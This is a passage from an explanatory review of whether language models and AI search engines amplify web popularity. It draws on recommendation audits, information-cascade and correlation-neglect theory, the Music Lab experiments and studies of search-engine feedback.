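# Do Language Models Amplify What Is Already Popular on the Web?

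## The question and how an answer could be measured

Language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that produce text after training on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web. People increasingly ask them questions they used to type into a search engine, such as what to buy, what to believe and where to read more. Some brands, claims and websites appear on the web far more often than others, and researchers have begun to ask whether language models pass on this inequality unchanged or enlarge it by making what is already popular more so. Sociologists use the term "Matthew effect" for the general pattern in which those already well known gain further recognition faster than others of equal merit.

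People ask language models questions such as "Which running shoe should I buy?" A model can answer from what it retains of its training, or it can search the web first. Web popularity affects the answer differently in each case.

### Two routes from the web to the answer

Model memory is what a model retains from training. During training, the model predicts the next word (or fragment of a word) in a vast number of passages, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors. If thousands of pages put a certain brand after words like "the best running shoe is", that brand becomes a likely continuation of those words, while a brand mentioned on only three pages hardly does. This happens even though the model stores no table of brands or tally of how often each one occurred. Later rounds of training, in which people or other models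 rate whole answers, can shift these tendencies in either direction. A shoe that came out after the developer collected the training text is missing from model memory, however good it is.

In retrieval, the model turns the request into one or more search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the software places text from those pages in the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it writes. The model then writes an answer, usually with links to its sources. A product that works this way is called an AI search engine. Popularity can affect the answer at several points. Search engines rank pages partly by signs of popularity such as links from other sites, only a handful of pages reach the prompt, and those pages may all list the same four shoes.

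Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put 80 shopping questions to three commercial systems, with web search off and with it on, to separate what the systems recall from what they find by searching. The questions concerned sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel in Italy. None named a brand, so with search off, a brand name in the answer can only come from memory. The researchers asked each question ten times in every setting, both on its own and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer, which gave 19,200 answers.

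The search-on setting can mix retrieval with memory. Given the option to search the web, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in only 44% of its calls, against 98% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 100% for Perplexity's Sonar. Memory can also influence which pages a search returns. GPT-5.5 writes its first query before it receives any web results, so if that query contains a brand name, the name came from memory or from the request itself. Monaco and colleagues also checked whether each recommended brand appeared in the text of the sources that the engine returned. A brand that appears in none of them probably came from memory, while one that does appear may have come from either memory or retrieval.

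Shoppers see a written answer for only some of their searches. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sent the same queries to Google in 2024 and 2025 and recorded when it showed an AI Overview, the written summary that Google places above its ordinary results. By 2025, an Overview appeared for 13% of shopping queries worldwide and for 60% of queries phrased as questions, and the request about running shoes belongs to both groups.

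### Claims, named things and websites

Suppose a model's answer names a best-selling shoe, says that soft cushioning protects the knees, and links to a physiotherapist's little-read blog. The shoe, the claim and the blog can each be popular in a different sense. A named thing, such as a brand, a scientific paper or a piece of software, is popular when many pages mention it or many people search for it. A claim is popular when many pages assert it. A website is popular when many people visit it or many other sites link to it.

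This imaginary answer favours a popular brand and an obscure website. An answer could also do the reverse, recommending a shoe from a six-person workshop and linking to a review in a national newspaper. Evidence about one kind of popularity therefore does not apply to another, and studies that seem to contradict each other have sometimes counted different things. Monaco and colleagues count mentions and citations separately. A brand is mentioned when its name appears in the answer and cited when its official site is among the sources. An answer that praises a shoe but links only to a magazine's test of it mentions the brand without citing it. Aral and colleagues sorted the linked websites by traffic, so their results do not show which shoes the summaries recommend.

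Claims are the hardest of the three to count. A brand name varies only in spelling, but the same claim can be worded in many ways, and a page may repeat it only to deny it.

### Reproduction, amplification and flattening

Whether a system makes popular things more popular depends on how an item's share of the input compares with its share of the output. The system reproduces popularity if the two shares are equal, amplifies it if the most popular items have a larger share of the output, and flattens it if they have a smaller one.

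A single number, the amplification exponent g, can describe all three. The output share is proportional to the input share raised to the power g. For two shoes A and B with input shares a and b, the output share of A is

a^g / (a^g + b^g).

Suppose A has 60% of the mentions and B has 40%. With g = 1, the shares stay the same. With g = 2, the formula squares the shares to get 0.36 and 0.16, then divides each by their sum, 0.52, so A ends with about 69% and B with about 31%. With g = 0.5, it takes square roots instead, 0.775 and 0.632, and dividing each by their sum gives A about 55% and B about 45%.

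Real markets have more than two products, and the same exponent can have a much larger effect in them. The right-hand column below shows an invented market in which one brand has 20% of the mentions and eighty small brands have 1% each.

| g | Two shoes, 60% and 40% of mentions | Leading brand with 20%, against eighty brands with 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 / 45 | 5% |
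| 1 | 60 / 40 | 20% |
| 2 | 69 / 31 | 83% |

An exponent of 2 has a mild effect when two shoes have similar shares of the mentions. But when one shoe has a fifth of the mentions and the rest are split among many small rivals, that shoe can get five sixths of the recommendations.

These shares describe many answers taken together. A single reply may recommend only one shoe, so a researcher has to ask the same question repeatedly, or ask many similar questions, to measure a share. A system that names the most-mentioned shoe every time turns a 60/40 split into 100/0, which is the limit of the formula as g grows. This can happen simply because the system always gives the likeliest answer, even if it has no special preference for famous brands.

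The threshold at g = 1 matters most if answers end up back on the web. In the extreme case, each round of answers becomes the entire web from which the next round draws. With g = 2, the 60/40 split then becomes 69/31, then 84/16, then 96/4. With g = 0.5 it moves towards 50/50, and it stays at 60/40 only if g is exactly 1.

A single exponent is still a simplification. A system might exaggerate the lead of the top three brands and treat all the others alike, and then no single g would fit. Items that never appear in any answer also fit the formula poorly, because it gives every item with some input share a nonzero output share. Monaco and colleagues include a brand in a sector's analysis only if at least one engine mentions it five times or more. This is a sensible way to limit noise, but it excludes brands that the engines never mention. Most of those are presumably obscure, so the measured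 advantage of popular brands is probably somewhat too small.

### The choice of baseline

Whether an engine amplifies popularity can depend on the source of the input share. Suppose an AI search engine recommends shoe A 65% of the time and shoe B 35% of the time. If A has 60% of web mentions, the engine amplifies, with g at about 1.5. If A has 75% of the places in ordinary search results, the engine flattens, with g at about 0.6, and a shopper who switches from ordinary search to AI search will see more of B. If runners who had tried both shoes would split evenly between them, the engine tilts the market towards A, but no value of g describes the tilt because equal shares stay equal when raised to the same power.

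The share of web mentions is the natural baseline for judging what a model does with its training text. This share is hard to obtain because developers rarely publish that text, so researchers use substitutes. Monaco and colleagues used the average monthly number of Google searches for a brand's name in Italy over twelve months, on a scale where each step up means ten times as many searches. Search volume measures what people look up, which overlaps with what web pages mention but isn't the same. For example, a product recall can increase searches for a brand.

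Ordinary search is the better baseline for measuring what changes when people move to AI search. Aral and colleagues used this baseline and found that Google's AI Overviews link to the 1,000 websites with the most traffic more often than its ordinary results do, and to other websites less often. But ordinary search is already biased towards popular pages, so an AI search engine could match it exactly and still amplify popularity relative to the web as a whole.

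Comparing a model's recommendations with what people would choose for themselves comes closest to answering the question a shoemaker or a competition authority would ask. It is also the most expensive comparison to make, because it requires sales records or an experiment with real shoppers. Runners' own choices aren't a neutral baseline either, because they already reflect advertising, shelf space and what other runners wear.

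A correlation with popularity alone doesn't include this comparison. In the two-shoe example, A comes out ahead at every value of g above zero, even at 0.5, where the system shrinks A's lead. So popular brands can appear more often in answers whether the system amplifies, reproduces or flattens their lead. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, engines cited brands in the most-searched fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. If that fifth attracted 80% of searches, its brands averaged four times as many searches as the average brand, and even a ratio of 2.8 would be flattening by that baseline. The paper's title may still be right, but the ratio alone cannot establish it.

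Quality also complicates the measurement. Popular shoes may be popular because they are good, in which case a system that judged shoes perfectly would mostly recommend popular ones. Popularity bias means favouring an item because it is popular, beyond what its quality or fit to the request warrants. It therefore differs from amplification. If A is the better shoe for nine runners in ten, an engine that recommends it to nine in ten amplifies its 60% share of mentions but shows no bias. An engine that reproduces the 60/40 split when A and B are equally good amplifies nothing, yet gives A an unearned advantage. Observing live engines cannot distinguish these cases, because a famous brand's name and the content of its pages appear together. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that holds the page fixed and changes the name.

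### What most people say and what is best

Someone who asks "Which running shoe should I buy?" could want to know which shoe most people recommend or which shoe is best for them. Popularity is a fair answer to the first question if the system counts runners' recommendations, since the shoe that most web pages mention may not be the one that most runners recommend. The shoe that suits the most people may still be a bad choice for a runner with wide feet and a sore Achilles tendon, so popularity is only a clue to which shoe is best for a particular person.

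A model can at least make clear whether its answer reports prominence or judges quality. An earlier edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example in which a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas (OpenAI, 2025). The approved reply lists some who "seem to have the most online presence", which describes them only as prominent. If the reply had called the same people the best agents in Plano, it would have presented prominence as quality, and the user would have had no way to notice.

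*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends for its models, says that Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It also says that Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and, because it talks with so many people at once, prefer ways of helping that do not lead to "a homogenization of views".

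How well popularity indicates quality depends on how it came about. Established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers, as Monaco and colleagues point out. If ten thousand runners each try several shoes and settle on the same one, their choices are some evidence of its quality. Their choices add very little if they bought it because everyone else had it. This happens in an information cascade, where people copy earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves. Similarly, fifty articles that recommend a shoe may all rely on one magazine's test, and a reader or a model that treats them as fifty separate tests makes an error known as correlation neglect.

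## Theory: when popularity stops being evidence

### The case for counting heads

The classic argument for trusting a popular answer is a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) sets out its conditions. A group decides by majority vote between two answers, one of which is right. Each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the members judge independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, if every runner has a two-thirds chance of picking the better of two shoes, a majority is right 74% of the time in a group of three, 88% in a group of 11, and more than 99.9% in a group of 101.

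A unanimous vote is even stronger evidence. A runner who is right two times in three is twice as likely to pick a shoe if it is the better one than if it is the worse one, so each independent vote for a shoe doubles the odds that it is better. If the odds start even, twenty independent votes for the same shoe raise them to 2^20 to 1, or about a million to 1.

All of this assumes independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated" among real voters. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. Even moderate dependence makes unanimous errors much more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives figures for panels of 14 simulated advisers, each right 70% of the time. If the advisers err independently, all 14 agree on the wrong answer about once in twenty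 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores that determine which advisers are right, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66.

### Information cascades

People's choices stop being independent when they can see what others chose. Two papers written independently and published in 1992 showed that this can mislead a whole crowd even if everyone reasons perfectly.

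*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the problem with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people know that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each also has a private clue, as reliable as everyone else's. Ninety-nine of the clues favour B, but the person with the only clue for A chooses first and goes to A. The next person works out what that clue must have been. It cancels her own clue for B, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her clue, so the person behind her learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All hundred people end up in A, although their clues together make it practically certain that B is better.

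In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often this kind of copying goes wrong. In their model, people choose one after another between two options that start out equally likely to be better. Each person receives a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Someone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose the options are shoes A and B, and p is 2/3.

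Ana chooses first and follows her signal, so her choice reveals it. Suppose she buys A. If Ben's signal also favours A, he buys A. If his signal favours B, it cancels Ana's and he tosses a coin. Carla, who comes next, sees two purchases of A. She knows Ana's signal for certain, but Ben may have bought A on the toss of a coin. The probability of seeing two purchases of A is

if A is better: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

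if B is better: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.

The two purchases therefore favour A by 2.5 to 1. A private signal for B favours B by only 2 to 1, so Carla buys A even if her own signal is for B. Later buyers therefore can't infer her signal from her purchase, so they face the same odds and also buy A, which is called an information cascade. If Ana and Ben had bought different shoes, Carla would have concluded that their signals cancelled out, and the process would have started again with her. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is about one in 1,800.

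The cascade settles on the wrong shoe with probability 2/7, or about 29%. For any signal accuracy, the probability that it is right is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which comes to 5/7, or about 71%, when p is 2/3. A runner who ignored everyone else would be right 67% of the time, so even an endless line of predecessors adds less than five percentage points. If the runners could see one another's signals, later buyers would become almost certain of the right answer. Copying choices achieves only a seventh of that possible improvement.

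After twenty purchases of A in a row, the odds in its favour are still 2.5 to 1, because the last eighteen buyers would have bought A whatever their own signals were. Someone who treated the purchases as twenty independent judgments would put the odds at about a million to 1.

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a little new information can overturn it. Suppose a magazine publishes a test that favours B and is only as reliable as one runner's signal. The test cuts the odds for A from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1, and the next runner with a private signal for B will buy B. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, also show that an early expert can make the crowd less accurate. If the first person is known to have a slightly better signal than the others, everyone copies her immediately, so the crowd's choice reflects only her information.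 They mention a Talmudic rule under which judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from simply following senior ones.

The model fits bestseller lists and bare recommendations better than detailed reviews. A reviewer who describes how a shoe's sole wore down over 500 kilometres reveals the signal as well as the choice, and readers can combine such signals. People also converge on the same product for reasons other than inferring its quality from others' choices. A programming tool with many users may have more add-ons and more people who can answer questions, in which case popularity is part of what makes the tool good. Still, the Music Lab experiment showed path dependence in practice, as separate groups of listeners who could see downloads within their own group produced very different song rankings.

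A language model could in principle prevent a cascade by giving people better private information. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner, such as an AI assistant, that pays to make each person's signal more or less precise. In the model, people use their own signals again once those signals are more reliable than the public belief. If the public belief is at 71%, a signal that is right 75% of the time is enough. A planner that wants to sell one particular option sometimes makes the signals less precise instead. The model assumes that people's signals err independently. This is doubtful if they all consult the same assistant, because a mistake in its training could mislead all of them in the same direction.

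### What dependent reports are worth

In a cascade, every choice after the first two is a pure copy. Web pages more often overlap in part. Ten articles about a shoe may all draw on one magazine's test, while each writer also tried the shoe for an afternoon. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If k reports are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors with correlation r, that number is

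k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) derives the formula from a model with one shared source. Suppose a magazine measures a shoe's cushioning with some error, and each article that repeats the result adds its own error. Averaging more articles reduces the error they add, but not the magazine's. If S is the variance (the average squared size) of the magazine's error and N is the variance of the error each article adds, a single article's error has variance S + N, and the error of an average of k articles has variance S + N/k. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula, with r equal to S/(S + N), the shared fraction of an article's error variance. As k grows, the result approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

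| Correlation of errors (r) | 2 reports | 10 reports | 50 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.8 are thus worth about 1.2 independent ones, and another thousand would hardly help. Even a low correlation matters when there are many reports. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies the formula to scientific trials and points out that, at a correlation of 0.1, both 100 trials and 1,000 trials are worth about ten independent ones.

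The formula also describes panels of language models well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine models that judged the same items. Together, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models of the same kind could not raise the total above about 2.6. When several chatbots give the same answer, their agreement may therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems.

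The formula is exact if the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), but only approximate for yes-or-no verdicts. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026), which also tests whether language models double count, calculates the exact value of three agreeing reports from one source when each report is right 65% of the time. They are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, and 1.27 at 0.6. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, which are slightly too high. In both cases the extra reports still add some evidence, which a reader who counted each source only once would discard.

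A reader also has to know how the reports are related, and their text may not show this. Bara proves this with two reports that agree, each right 70% of the time. They are 70% likely to be right if one is a copy of the other, and about 84% likely if they are independent. A reader who sees only the two reports has to give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be off by at least seven percentage points in at least one of them. Similar wording can be a clue to copying, but independent testers may describe the same defect in nearly the same words, and a rewritten press release may look original. Language models and human readers face the same limit unless they can trace where a report came from.

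### Repetition mistaken for confirmation

People who neglect correlation treat dependent reports as if r were zero. Bara cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) in which people systematically double counted information from common sources. The buyers in the cascade model do not make this mistake. Carla and everyone behind her know that the purchases after hers add no information, so one new test can change their minds. A crowd that neglects correlation would become more confident with every copied purchase. After twenty purchases it would put the odds at a million to 1, and a test that favoured B by 2 to 1 would barely change its view.

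DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, study a related error in conversation. People with persuasion bias fail to account for repetition in what they hear. If a runner tells two friends about a shoe and both mention it to a third, the third friend counts one experience twice. In a network of such people, a person's influence on the group's opinion depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. A claim from a much-quoted website could gain influence in the same way without being more accurate.

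Anyone who controls several outlets can also exploit this error. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, shows that a media owner can manipulate readers who correctly judge how informative each outlet is but overlook the connections between outlets. Checking the reliability of each source separately would not protect a reader.

### How early luck becomes lasting rank

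Popularity can produce more popularity even if nobody draws any conclusion from it. A person may link to a page simply because it was the one they found. The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "Matthew effect" in 1968 when writing about how scientists receive credit. In 1976, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price developed the idea into a mathematical model of citations, which he called cumulative advantage. In his model, new citations go to papers roughly in proportion to the number they already have, with a small allowance that gives uncited papers a chance. Most papers then stay obscure while a few collect a great many citations.

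A version with two equally good shoes shows the role of luck. Each shoe starts with one mention, and the probability that it gets the next one equals its current share of all mentions. The shares fluctuate widely at first, then settle, because one more mention hardly changes a share based on thousands. A shoe's final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, so in half of all histories one shoe ends up with more than three quarters of the mentions. The shoe that happens to get the first new mention finishes ahead in three out of four histories.

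In this process, the amplification exponent g, introduced above, is exactly 1. Each new mention leaves the shares unchanged on average, but equal shoes usually end up with unequal shares. A system that merely reproduces popularity can therefore preserve an accidental lead indefinitely, so finding no amplification does not show that the leaders deserve their position.

Better quality helps, but slowly. Suppose runners are 10% more likely to mention A than B when both have been mentioned equally often. A will eventually overtake B, but over a million mentions the typical ratio of A's mentions to B's grows only by a factor of about 3.5, so bad luck at the start can still leave A behind.

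### An AI trained on the beliefs it shapes

None of these models includes a system that learns from the crowd and then answers the crowd's questions. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds one to a standard model of social learning. Everyone in the model wants to know the same quantity, such as how many kilometres a shoe lasts, and starts with a private estimate. The estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, so the best belief the group could reach is their simple average. In every round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. This builds in persuasion bias, because the same original estimate can reach a person by several routes and be counted again each time.

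The AI in the model is also an average. Training weights determine how much each person's belief counts in its data, and a number ρ between 0 and 1 sets its update speed:

new AI output = ρ × old AI output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs.

A low ρ means fast updating. People then mix the AI's output into their own beliefs, some relying on it more than others. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone eventually reaches the same belief and give an exact formula for it.

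Their main results concern a majority and a minority whose members mostly listen to their own group. In one example, the majority is two thirds of the population, and people are five times as likely to be connected to any given member of their own group as to any given member of the other. The majority's estimates should determine 67% of the final belief. Without an AI they determine 76%, because minority members hear more from the majority than majority members hear from them. The table gives the majority's influence once people consult an AI, calculated from the formula with ρ = 0.1 for fast updating and ρ = 0.9 for slow.

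| Majority's weight in training | Reliance on the AI | Fast updating | Slow updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 20% in both groups | 72% | 69% |
| 67% | majority 1%, minority 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 90% | 20% in both groups | 81% | 86% |

In the top row, the AI improves on the 76% whether it updates quickly or slowly. A slow AI does better because it retains the original estimates, which it collected before people had influenced one another. A fast AI follows current beliefs, in which the majority already has too much influence. In the middle row, the minority depends heavily on the AI and the majority hardly uses it. With the same training weights, the AI now makes matters worse if it updates quickly but still helps if it updates slowly. In the bottom row, the training data overrepresent the majority, and slow updating preserves that error too.

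The central theorem generalizes the contrast between the upper two rows. Acemoglu and colleagues ask which training weights would improve learning for every pattern of reliance and across a wide range of segregation. They prove that practically no weights do so if the AI updates faster than a threshold speed, while a whole range of weights do if it updates more slowly. This test is demanding because it includes extreme patterns of reliance, so the theorem does not imply that a fast AI usually does harm.

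They also prove that if both groups rely on the AI equally, a large enough training weight on the majority always makes learning worse, and the error grows as the groups become more segregated. For a two-thirds majority, any weight above 80% has this effect. If people rely only lightly on the AI, giving the minority a training weight above one half improves learning at moderate levels of segregation but worsens it when the groups are either well mixed or very separate.

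Another pair of results compares one global AI with specialized local ones, each trained on the group with first-hand knowledge of a topic. The local systems improve learning on every topic. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because no single set of training weights can favour the best-informed group on every topic.

Some of the assumptions match real systems fairly well. Some groups write far more of the web than others, people differ in how much they rely on AI, and AI-generated text can end up in later training data. Both update speeds also have rough counterparts. Model memory changes only when a developer trains a new version, while an AI search engine can retrieve a page published this morning. The risk the theorem links to update speed therefore applies more directly to retrieval.

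Other assumptions fit less well. People in the model receive no new evidence after the start, whereas real runners keep wearing out shoes, and that experience could correct a shared mistake. The single set of training weights is also doubtful for a language model, which can draw on physiotherapists for a question about knees and on mechanics for one about gearboxes. If it does this well, it behaves more like the local systems, and the result against a global one applies to it much less. There are also several competing AI systems in practice, which Acemoglu and colleagues leave to future work.

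A real model can read the reasons people give and look for the original test instead of averaging opinions. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) shows that a more sophisticated way of learning from opinions alone would not always be enough. Its learners work out from data how much weight each of the others' predictions deserves. A central learner that sees only those predictions can still fail badly when the people around it collectively have all the information needed for a perfect answer. This happens when a fact is useless by itself but decisive in combination with another. The person who holds it makes a prediction that doesn't reflect it, so the fact never reaches the central learner.

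## Popularity feedback among people, in search engines and in recommender systems

A real market runs only once, so a bestseller list can't show how much of a book's success came from quality and how much from early luck. To separate the two, researchers have run artificial markets repeatedly, cast votes at random and simulated shoppers. Most of this work predates chatbots, but it concerns the same kind of loop, in which popularity influences choices and choices add to popularity.

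### One music market, run eight times

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Most of the visitors came from a website for teenagers. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The software randomly assigned each visitor in this second group to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started at zero. Because every world had the same songs and the same kind of audience, large differences between their final charts had to come from visitors influencing one another.

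Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts, so quality here means only appeal to this audience. They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top for visitors who saw the counts.

The study measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. It measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between pairs of worlds. For example, if a song took 2%, 4% and 9% of the downloads in three worlds, the pairs differ by 2, 5 and 7 percentage points, or about 4.7 on average.

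In both versions, songs' shares were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, so showing the counts amplified the lead of popular songs. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were larger in the second version. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

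The second version made the counts more prominent and put popular songs where people look first, so its larger effects may come from trust in other people's choices, reluctance to scroll, or both.

### How far good songs recover

In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether false popularity could become real. After a start-up period, they swapped the chart positions and download counts of the most and least popular songs in two worlds, then those of the second and 47th, and so on. From then on, the software added real downloads to the false counts. They concluded that for most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs recovered. Visitors to the reversed worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall.

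Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the data and drew a more optimistic conclusion. The reversal had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and in all 20 the better song then gained on it. Even the best song, which had dropped to the bottom of a long list, regained its lead among later visitors. In the second half of the experiment, it had 75 downloads in one world and 99 in the other, against 74 and 58 for the song that had taken its place. False leads were shrinking, but many remained when the experiment ended, so both conclusions fit the data.

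The original Music Lab data show a similar trend. Van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and found that the correlation between popularity and quality rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the version that listed songs in random order, it rose from an average of 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 expected if visitors had chosen on quality alone. In the version that listed popular songs first, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, well short of the expected 0.75.

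A bad choice can stay on top only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose that only 15% of people would choose shoe A over shoe B on their own, but by accident 95 of the first 100 buyers choose A. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd's, the next buyer chooses A with a probability of 55%, halfway between 15% and 95%. That is less than 95%, so A's share falls and eventually returns to 15%. This can take a long time. A still has about 55% of all purchases after 400 buyers, and about 23% after 10,000.

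Van de Rijt found that people's responses to popularity were weak enough to allow this kind of correction in six earlier sets of experiments. In one, a laboratory version of the cascade model, people guessed which of two urns a ball came from after seeing earlier guesses. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next ones were wrong too. Perfectly rational players would have copied more, because they would have known how little evidence their own ball provided. In another experiment, showing people that a petition had over a million signatures instead of fewer than 100 raised their willingness to sign from 62% to only 67%. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with seven two-way choices, including pictures, songs and election candidates, and continued it until each option's share settled. The option that people preferred on their own won every time.

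These results apply when everyone can see both options and neither becomes more useful by being popular. Van de Rijt excludes cases in which limited shelf space or unequal media attention hides the less popular option. A shopping answer that lists three shoes is such a case, because a reader can't correct the crowd's mistake by choosing a shoe that the answer leaves out.

### The effect of one random vote

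Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tried a much smaller intervention on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they divided 101,281 comments into those that received one false up-vote, those that received one false down-vote, and a control group that received neither. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. A false down-vote also attracted more down-votes, but other readers compensated with up-votes, so it had no lasting effect on average.

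Random assignment was essential because a comment with a high early rating may simply be a good comment. Taylor (2013), summarizing the experiment in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the false votes changed people's opinions rather than just attracting voters who were already more generous. Up-votes attracted more up-votes in the topics of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology or general news.

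A similar experiment on Reddit itself produced a partly opposite result. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes in samples of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. An up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments. A down-vote lowered the final score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, so here readers did not cancel out the random down-votes.

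The difference may be due to how the sites rank comments. Reddit sorts comments by score and by default displays only the top 200, so a down-vote can hide a comment from people who might have voted it back up. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time alone. The size of the Reddit effects is less certain, because a few posts and comments have very high scores that can dominate an average.

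### Do search engines entrench popular pages?

In the early 2000s, a similar worry arose about search engines. Google had become successful with PageRank, which scores a page by the number of links to it and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. Ranking by links puts popular pages at the top, where more people find them and link to them.

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, tried to calculate how strong this feedback could become. They compared a web on which people only follow links with one on which they only use a search engine. On the first, visits to a page are proportional to its popularity. For the second, Cho and Roy combined two regularities from real data. Clicks on a result fall with its position r in proportion to r^(−3/2), and a page's position falls with its PageRank P in proportion to P^(−3/2). Putting the second into the first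 gives

visits ∝ (P^(−3/2))^(−3/2) = P^(9/4).

This is an amplification exponent of 2.25, with popularity as the input and visits as the output. If 90% of users like one page and 10% like another, the first gets nine times as many visits on a web without search, but 140 times as many on a web where everyone searches.

The model also predicted that an excellent new page would take 66 times as long to become popular when everyone uses search as it would without search. This figure depends heavily on how many admirers the page starts with, which Cho and Roy set at one per 100 million users. With one per 10 million, their formula gives a figure of only about four.

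Cho and Roy also examined real links by downloading the pages of 154 websites twice, seven months apart. Among 7.8 million pages, the fifth with the most links gained more than 70% of the new ones, and the bottom 60% gained almost none. But relative to the links they already had, pages in the second-highest fifth gained more than those in the top fifth. The comparison can't show how much search engines contributed, because the most-linked pages might have gained most of the new links without them.

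Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested the prediction against traffic data. For 28,164 sites, they took counts of incoming links from Yahoo and of visits from Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. Traffic rose more slowly than links, with an exponent of about 0.8 over much of the range. For each exponent, the table shows how many times as much traffic a site gets as another site when it has 100 times as many links.

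| Basis | Exponent | Traffic relative to the less-linked site |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by Fortunato and colleagues | 0.8 | 40 times |
| People only follow links | 1 | 100 times |
| Search model with Fortunato and colleagues' estimates | 1.8 | 4,000 times |
| Search model with Cho and Roy's estimates | 2.25 | 32,000 times |

The two papers differ mainly in that Cho and Roy's search engine always returns the same pages in the same order, while Fortunato and colleagues let people search for different things. Cho and Roy acknowledged that their assumption was unrealistic for the web as a whole, but considered it reasonable for a single query such as "XML". Most queries match only a small part of the web, so a page with few links can come first in a search for running shoes for wide feet and a sore Achilles tendon. When Fortunato and colleagues added the sizes of the result lists for real queries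 to their model, its predictions matched the traffic data well, even though PageRank still determined the order of the results.

The two accounts are compatible, because popular pages may dominate each common query while different queries send people to different sites. The traffic data do not show whether popular pages dominate individual queries, and they include visits from links, bookmarks and emails as well as searches. They do show that a plausible model of feedback can greatly overstate how concentrated a whole market is. For AI search, the corresponding question is whether detailed requests lead to different brands and sources or keep producing the same few.

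### The recommender loop

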